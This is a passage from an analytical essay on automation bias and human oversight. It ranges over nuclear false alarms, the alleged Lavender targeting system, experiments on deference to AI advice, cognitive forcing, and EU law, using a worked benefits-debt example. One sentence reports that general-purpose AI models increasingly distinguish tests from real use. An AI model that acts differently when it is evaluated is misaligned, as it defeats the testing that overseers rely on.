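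Hart and Goldwater's interviews suggest that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. One display showed 220 missiles as having already landed. Yet the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference 24 minutes after the first false reading, and another airborne command post took off over the Pacific.

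(It was in one of these incidents that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call President Carter when Odom rang again to say that other systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) puts it in June 1980.)

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system had worked, because people recognised the error and prevented anything irreversible. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) argues instead that a human in the loop guarantees little. The officers had direct evidence that no attack was under way but still gave weight to random numbers on a screen. When NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, the false warnings came back on 6 June, and SAC sent its crews to the bombers again.

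The officers seem to have judged the data correctly and then followed procedures that didn't depend on their judgement. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers after *any* indication of an attack. The rule made some sense, because bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape and crews can switch their engines off again. But an alert was also risky. When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see one and respond with their own, a defence official could only say he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

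Afterwards, SAC told its duty officers that under most conditions they should compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. NORAD also installed a display that let its staff see what it was sending to the other command posts, which they had been unable to do before.

### What Stanislav Petrov relied on

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from Soviet satellites. His screen showed an American missile launch, and then four more. It rated the alert's reliability as "highest", he recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). Under the protocol, he was supposed to decide from the computer's readouts, but he telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction.

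Petrov doubted the alarm mainly because he expected a real American attack to be massive. He thought nobody would start a war with just five missiles (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). This was good reasoning if he was right about American plans. For example, if 1% of real attacks and 10% of false alarms would look like five launches, seeing five launches divides the odds of an attack by ten.

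He told the BBC that he had two other reasons to doubt the alert. It had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks so smoothly that he was suspicious, and radar operators had seen no missiles. The radar evidence may have been weaker than it sounds. Ground radars could detect a missile only after it rose above the horizon, so they would also have shown nothing in the first minutes of a real attack.

The five reported launches were not independent pieces of evidence. Forden and colleagues think high clouds above a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into a single satellite's sensors. As more clouds caught the light, the computer counted more launches. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that watched the same missile fields from a different angle.

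Several levels of command stood between Petrov and any launch, and Soviet plans at the time probably also called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. The common claim that he prevented a nuclear war may therefore be overstated. Still, he couldn't be sure what his superiors would do, and he put the odds that the attack was real at 50–50. He also believed that his colleagues, who had only military training, would have passed the alarm on, so a government that relies on someone like Petrov also relies on who happens to be on duty.

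### The allegations about Lavender

Missile warnings are rare enough for officers to investigate each one. When a system generates thousands of targets, people may have little time to check each one. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published *Lavender*, in which Abraham (2024) alleged that the Israeli army had used a system of that name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza for assassination with little human oversight.

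According to Fortune (2024), the report said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes an anonymous source who usually spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure it was a man. The army allegedly knew that about 10% of the system's results were wrong. Fortune could not verify the claims.

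If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people should not have been on the list. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name could approve the whole list in about 26 eight-hour days. Checking that a target was male could reveal that the system had marked a woman by mistake, but not that it had marked a civilian man.

The 10% figure presumably describes the people on the list rather than the whole population. Gaza has roughly 2 million people, so a system that wrongly marked 10% of all civilians would have produced a list of about 200,000. But even a list that is 90% right may not justify a strike, because other people may die with the target. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* describes a further allegation, that a system called Where's Daddy? alerted the army when marked people returned home, often to their families. If C is the loss from killing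 bystanders, which happens whether or not the output is right, the threshold becomes:

p > (L1 + C) / (L1 + L2)

Suppose a strike on the wrong man takes one life and sparing a real militant leads to four deaths. With no bystanders, the threshold for striking is a 20% probability that the target is a militant. If the strike would also kill three other people, the threshold rises to 80%, and if it would kill more than four, even certainty about the target isn't enough. According to Fortune's account, most people on the list were of low importance, so sparing them would have done less harm and the threshold would have been higher still.

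The army denied the central allegation, saying that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and that analysts had to examine targets independently, according to The Washington Times (2024). Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes a reply in which the army called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. These statements don't settle how the army used the system, because a database can still supply names, and a requirement to examine each target doesn't establish how long officers spent doing so.

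Later assessments also disagree. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, written almost nine months into the war, concluded that the army's AI tools had been more about speed than accuracy. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) criticised the tools for relying on faulty data and inexact approximations. But *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) calls the claim that operators had only seconds "likely incorrect", citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024. It argues that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike.

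If they are right, careless checking was less of a problem than +972 reported, and the main question is what threshold the commanders set. An operator who carefully confirms that a name meets too low a standard will still approve the wrong people.

### Experiments on military decisions

The debate about Lavender is partly over whether people in the military would accept wrong advice from an algorithm. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least AI background tended to distrust the algorithm, those with a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the most.

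Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the original public sample who were of similar age and had attended university. The main results cover the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to work out the right answer:

| | General public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
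| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, share of all rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, share of rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, share of all rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. They also changed their answers more often when they heard that the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5% of the time, compared with 4.6%). Whether the advice came from an AI or a person made almost no difference. These results are encouraging, since an adviser's test results are a better reason to trust it than the fact that it is a computer.

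Military training may not be the cause, though. The public got only 52% of the two-choice practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so they had more reason to take advice. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but the groups may have differed in other ways. The cadets were also students taking a 12-minute survey, and officers in combat may behave differently.

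Kahn and colleagues treat the last row of the table as algorithm aversion and conclude that people reject correct advice much more often than they accept wrong advice. That conclusion looks doubtful because the published comparison seems to include rounds in which the person already agreed with the AI. Someone who was right from the start would then count as having rejected correct advice. The public sample had 702 people, each with five easier rounds, and about 45% of the rounds had AI advice. That makes about 1,580 rounds with advice, close to the 1,592 in the published comparison.

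The experiment also made checking unusually easy, because participants could compare the aircraft's wings and tail with a guide. An officer given a name and a score has nothing similar to check them against unless someone provides the underlying intelligence. In the harder rounds, the picture hid one of the aircraft's features, so participants couldn't verify the advice. The researchers left those rounds out of the comparison.

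### When refusing a machine costs lives

Supporters of military AI expect it to make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian deaths, according to The Conversation. If they are right, a ban on acting on its outputs would also cause deaths. Suppose analysts working alone choose the wrong target in 20% of strikes, and analysts using a machine do so in 10%. In 1,000 strikes, refusing to use the machine would mean 200 wrong targets instead of 100. The deaths caused by that refusal would matter as much as those caused by the machine's errors, but it would be harder to identify the victims afterwards.

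This is a strong argument against holding machines to a higher standard than people. The threshold should be the same whether the evidence comes from an algorithm, an informant or an officer's hunch. But the argument works only if the number of strikes stays the same. If the machine finds targets fast enough for the army to carry out 5,000 strikes, a 10% error rate means 500 wrong targets, more than the analysts would have chosen on their own. The army would also hit more real targets, but once it has attacked the most dangerous people, each additional strike prevents less harm.

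Speed is one of the main attractions of these systems. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US military's Maven Smart System let 20 people match the performance of a targeting unit that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. They add that in the 2026 war against Iran, AI tools were important in helping US forces attack thousands of targets in a short time.

The army also has to know that the machine is more accurate. In a war it may never learn who died in a building, and it may count every man killed in a strike as a militant. An error rate based on such counts would make almost any system look accurate, much as the agency in the earlier example looked accurate because it counted only the errors it had corrected. The evidence needs to come from tests where the right answers are known and the conditions are similar to those in the field.

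### What governments have promised

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, updated in 2023, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" with a number. A system that only recommends names may not count as a weapon.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy urges states to train users to understand a system's limits and avoid automation bias. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, but it is not legally binding. A May 2025 draft from a United Nations expert group calls for measures to detect, correct or mitigate the bias "as much as possible".

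US Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that AI should not be in the loop or decide how and when to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. Human control would prevent a computer from ordering a launch, but a president could still order one because of a false warning on a screen. Humans made every decision in June 1980, when US warning screens falsely showed a Soviet missile attack.

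These commitments don't set a maximum error rate, a minimum time for the human check or the evidence the reviewer must see, which together largely determine whether human control works. The laws of war have a similar gap. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which neither the United States nor Israel has ratified, requires armies to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but doesn't specify how much doubt is enough.

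A more useful rule would make commanders state the losses they are assuming, and the threshold that follows from them, before they use a system. They would have to estimate p from realistic tests and the base rate, and give the person approving a strike evidence that could contradict the output. If the evidence fell short of the threshold, they could take only reversible steps.

This rule would probably forbid launching nuclear weapons on a warning alone. Even in the crisis example, two independent alarms gave a probability of 99.9%, below the 99.99% threshold. More kinds of sensor could raise the probability, but only if they didn't share a faulty computer or display, as the command posts did in 1979 and 1980. After the June alerts, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter in a memorandum published by the National Security Archive that short missile flight times made a semi-automated warning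 system necessary. Short flight times are a good reason to detect missiles quickly and get bombers off the ground, but a country whose submarines can retaliate later has much less reason to launch missiles it can't call back.

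## Ways to keep computer outputs open to challenge

A benefits agency can undo a mistaken demand for money, unlike a missile launch, but it has to find the mistake first. Suppose Marta, who works part-time in an EU country, gets a notice demanding €2,700. Her benefit falls by 50 cents for every euro she earns. She earned €900 a month and reported it correctly. Then her employer noticed a wrong tax code and sent the agency six months of payroll files again. The agency's program should have replaced the old files with the new ones, but it added them together, so she appears to have earned €1,800 a month:

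false debt = 6 × 0.5 × (€1,800 − €900) = €2,700

### Before the agency uses the program

Suppose the program checks a million records a year and produces 10,000 debt notices, of which 400 are wrong. The agency could truthfully report one false debt in every 2,500 checks. For someone holding a notice, the relevant figure is the share of notices that are wrong, which is 4%.

Even the 4% error rate is misleading for Marta. If 500 of the notices go to people like her, whose employers corrected a payroll file, and 300 of those are wrong, the error rate is 60% for her group and about 1% for everyone else. Publishing the rate for each group would show caseworkers which notices to examine closely and give Marta a good reason to dispute hers.

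To discover the 60%, somebody has to test the program on awkward cases, such as corrected files, two jobs or a change of name. An independent tester is more likely to include cases that the vendor overlooked. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act requires technical documentation to cover a system's accuracy for specific groups of people. But that documentation is mainly for regulators and the organisations that use the system, so Marta might never see it.

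Tests before launch also miss errors. According to Bengio and colleagues, these tests have become less reliable for general-purpose AI because models more often distinguish a test from real use. A payroll program won't do that, but its testers can only try the cases they think of, so the agency needs to keep checking a random sample of real notices after launch.

It could also keep a fault register, a searchable list of known faults and the cases they affect. The evidence for registers comes from disasters rather than experiments. Neither the hospital in Yakima nor the sub-postmasters could look up problems that other users had already reported. If another office had reported doubled wages in January, Marta's caseworker could search the register for "corrected payroll" and recognise the problem in minutes. A register works only if staff report faults and the owner lets other people read the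 reports.

### Deciding before seeing the output

A caseworker who sees "€2,700 overpaid" before she opens Marta's file may look for reasons to agree with it. Designers can counter this with a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think about a case before they accept an answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions on 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute. They had help from a simulated AI that identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, with or without a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. In the forcing versions, participants had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table gives the results for picking the ingredient:

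| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers (d = 0.66) and reduced the share of people who followed the AI's suggestion (d = 0.36). But forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing the wrong suggestion. The three forcing versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that making people answer first works better than making them wait. Showing the AI's confidence was no better than giving the explanation alone.

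Forcing did not improve overall accuracy. Judging from the published averages, when the AI was right, people answered correctly about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. An agency should therefore use forcing where approving a false debt is much worse than delaying a true one.

Participants also rated the forcing versions as more complex (2.95 out of 5, versus 2.64). When the AI was wrong, they tended to do worst with the systems they trusted and liked most, so an agency that chose software by staff satisfaction might pick the wrong one. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more from the forcing versions. On the full task, which included choosing the best substitute, their share of right answers when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. For the others, the rise from 3% to about 6% was not statistically significant.

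The staff time needed to stop each false debt depends on where the agency uses forcing. Suppose an independent calculation takes five minutes, and caseworkers, like the participants, follow wrong outputs 48% of the time with it and 64% without it. Requiring it for all 10,000 notices would take 833 hours and stop 64 more false debts, or 13 hours per debt. Requiring it only for the 500 notices that involve corrected payroll files would take 42 hours and stop 48 more, or less than an hour per debt.

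Newer tests have had less clear results. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. The researchers prompted some people to identify the plan's hidden assumptions and others to consider what would happen if a key step changed. People who saw the assumptions prompt accepted fewer flawed drafts than those who saw the "what if" prompt, but neither group differed significantly from people who saw no prompt. After the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, the assumptions prompt was associated with less accurate feedback than no prompt. *Who Does What?* (2026) also mentions studies in which cognitive forcing may have worsened automation bias or contributed to physicians' alert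 fatigue.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. So the order may affect the harm done by AI's errors more than it affects AI's benefits.

Marta's caseworker would catch the error by working out Marta's income from her payslips before looking at the debt. The payslips would give €900 a month, so the program's €1,800 would look wrong. If the caseworker used the agency's payroll record instead, even a careful calculation would give €1,800 and seem to confirm the debt. A confidence figure wouldn't help either, because the program only adds up wages and doesn't estimate the chance that it has counted a file twice.

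### When an explanation makes an error harder to catch

Explanations can make a checker more likely to accept an output, even though they should help her see where it went wrong. Buçinca and colleagues think this happens because studying each explanation takes effort, so people treat the presence of explanations as a sign that the system is competent. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

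Sources can have the same effect. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians answered multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. They answered alone first, then could change their answers after seeing those of an AI system called CORA, along with the sources it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

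The physicians also judged whether the cited sources supported CORA's answer. When they had first answered correctly and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support in the sources, but in only 8 of 23 if they saw some. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Still, even though they had answered first, physicians gave up their correct answer in most of the cases where they thought the sources supported CORA's wrong one.

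Trusting the citations was often reasonable. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question saw support in a source, and 65.8% when they did not. Because apparent support from a source usually accompanies a right answer, it will also be persuasive when the answer is wrong.

Liu and Gao summarise research suggesting that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. For Marta's debt, a list showing two payments of €900 for each month would let the caseworker see the problem in seconds, while a paragraph about how the agency matches income data would sound authoritative without helping anyone check the figure.

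### Measuring whether staff notice errors

The agency can find out whether its check works by adding false debts to the caseworkers' queue and counting how many they reject. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The planted debts have to include doubled wages, not just typing mistakes. Before sending notices, the agency must also remove any planted debts that the caseworkers approved.

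A small test gives only a rough estimate of one person's detection rate. If a caseworker catches 4 of 10 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from about 17% to 69%. If the whole office catches 20 of 50, the range narrows to about 28% to 54%. That is enough to show that the check misses many false debts, but not to explain why.

Planting too many errors would also distort the result. If 30% of the files were false, as 30% of the suggestions were in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, caseworkers would probably check more carefully than on an ordinary day, when only 4% are false.

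### From the notice to the correction

If the caseworker approves the debt anyway, the notice is Marta's first chance to object. A notice that says only "You were overpaid because your income was too high" gives her nothing to check. If it lists each payment the program counted, with its date and source, she can see that her wages were counted twice. The notice should also explain how to dispute the debt and by what date.

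Marta still wouldn't know why the wages appear twice, since her employer might really have reported two payments. With access to the payroll files, she or an adviser could see that the second set carried a correction code, which suggests that the error came from the agency's program. A log of the caseworker's actions would also help. If the caseworker approved the debt four seconds after opening the file, it would be hard to claim that she had checked Marta's income.

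The dispute then has to reach a person. Weggemans observes that when someone challenges a machine, it can often only repeat its output, and he calls for institutions that help people wronged by such systems. The person reviewing the dispute needs evidence from outside the program, such as Marta's bank statements or a call to her employer, and the power to cancel the debt. Someone also has to be responsible for the outcome. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a ration shop using Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, where no identifiable person was effectively responsible for denying someone food.

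The agency should not collect the money while the reviewer works. The US Supreme Court set a similar rule for welfare in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which held that the government must offer a hearing before it stops payments. Delay often costs the agency little. If 1,000 people dispute debts averaging €1,000 and the agency waits three months, at 4% annual interest it loses €10,000, or €10 per dispute. Some people will dispute a true debt to gain time, and some will have spent the money before the review ends. But if the agency takes €2,700 from Marta by mistake, she may miss several months' rent and lose her flat, and a later refund won't get it back.

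Suspension also stops the agency from benefiting from delay. If it can collect during a dispute, it has little reason to hurry, and Marta may accept a reduced debt just to end the deductions.

Cancelling her debt leaves the other 299 false debts from corrected files in place. Suppose 4% of all the people with false debts complain successfully. Of those 16 complaints, 12 involve corrected files. Only 5% of all notices involve such files, so the agency would expect fewer than one among the 16 if corrected files had nothing to do with the errors. It can spot this pattern only if its staff record the cause of each error, rather than just "debt cancelled". It can then recalculate all 500 notices involving corrected files and find the 288 people with false debts who never complained. After repaying them, it should add the fault to the register and include corrected files in its tests, so that a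 software update doesn't bring the error back.

### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A benefits agency would normally rely on the legal exception, and the authorising law must then contain suitable safeguards.

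Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, points out that if "solely" is read literally, any nominal human involvement avoids the restriction, so an agency has a reason to add a person who just approves the outputs. The right to human review also comes after the harm, and only helps people who know about it and can use it.

The EU's Court of Justice has since narrowed the loophole. In December 2023, it ruled in the SCHUFA case that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Marta could argue by analogy that the program decided her debt, even though a caseworker approved it. In February 2025, the court ruled that people can get an explanation of how an automated decision used their data, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough.

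Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to override an output. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely on outputs automatically, which the article calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU rule to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

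They see two problems with it. The duty falls on the company that supplies the system, but automation bias also depends on workload, training and other things the agency controls, although Article 26 does require the agency to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Awareness is also hard to enforce, because a single wrong decision rarely proves that the overseer was biased. They suggest that experts could look for signs of bias in evidence such as the time stamps on decisions. Even if overseers are aware of the bias, that may not achieve much, since Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify.

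If a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems harms someone, Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives that person a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation that used the system must provide the explanation, so the person does not have to go to the vendor.

These high-risk duties are not yet in force. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as welfare and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, so people may struggle to rely on it before those dates.

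Marta's notice might fall outside the AI Act. The Act covers AI systems that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits, but its definition of AI is not meant to include programs that only carry out rules written by people, such as a rule for adding up wages. So although the Act names automation bias, it may not cover the sort of simple program behind Horizon and Robodebt. The GDPR doesn't have this gap, because Article 22 applies to any kind of automated processing.

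### Green's objection to human oversight

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people can't reliably do the oversight these policies ask for, so the policies make bad systems look safe. They also let officials and vendors blame the person overseeing the system when something goes wrong.

His evidence goes beyond laboratory experiments. Police in London who used live face recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges elsewhere in the United States, like those in Kentucky, often overrule risk scores in ways that keep more people in jail. Green also sees a contradiction in human oversight itself, because agencies adopt an algorithm when it predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes.

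The skin-condition experiment supports him on this point. The published counts imply that CORA's answers were right in 87.5% of the cases and the physicians' final answers in 82.6%, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting everything CORA suggested.

But the contradiction is weaker where a person can get information the system lacks. Marta's caseworker doesn't need to be better at arithmetic than the program if she has the payslips. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, mentions a study in which some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. Adding information to a model helped predict these judges' decisions, but not those of judges who did worse. This suggests that the better judges were making good use of facts the algorithm didn't take into account.

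There is also less evidence about real oversight than Green's conclusion might suggest. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most oversight research is either theoretical or based on controlled, mostly artificial tasks. This makes it harder to say that human oversight fails in general, but it does not justify a government's use of untested oversight as its main safeguard.

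Laux and Ruschemeier partly answer the worry about legitimacy by reading Article 14 as requiring oversight that works, so an ineffective check would break the law. If courts agree, an agency could not defend itself just by pointing to the caseworker who approved Marta's debt. Proving that the check was ineffective would still be difficult.

Green would keep people involved in these decisions. He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency publish a written case for it, including evidence that any planned human checks work, and get approval through a public process. The algorithm's role would depend on how reliable it is and how much discretion the decision needs. On this view, a well-tested program could add up Marta's wages with little supervision, while a person should decide whether to waive a genuine debt because she can't afford to repay it.

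Officials can mislead this kind of review too, as the Robodebt proposal misled the Australian Cabinet. Publishing that proposal would have let welfare lawyers object before the first letters went out, but only if it had described the averaging honestly. Reviewers should therefore ask for results they can check. For Marta's agency, these would include the error rate for people with corrected payroll files and the number of planted false debts that caseworkers rejected.
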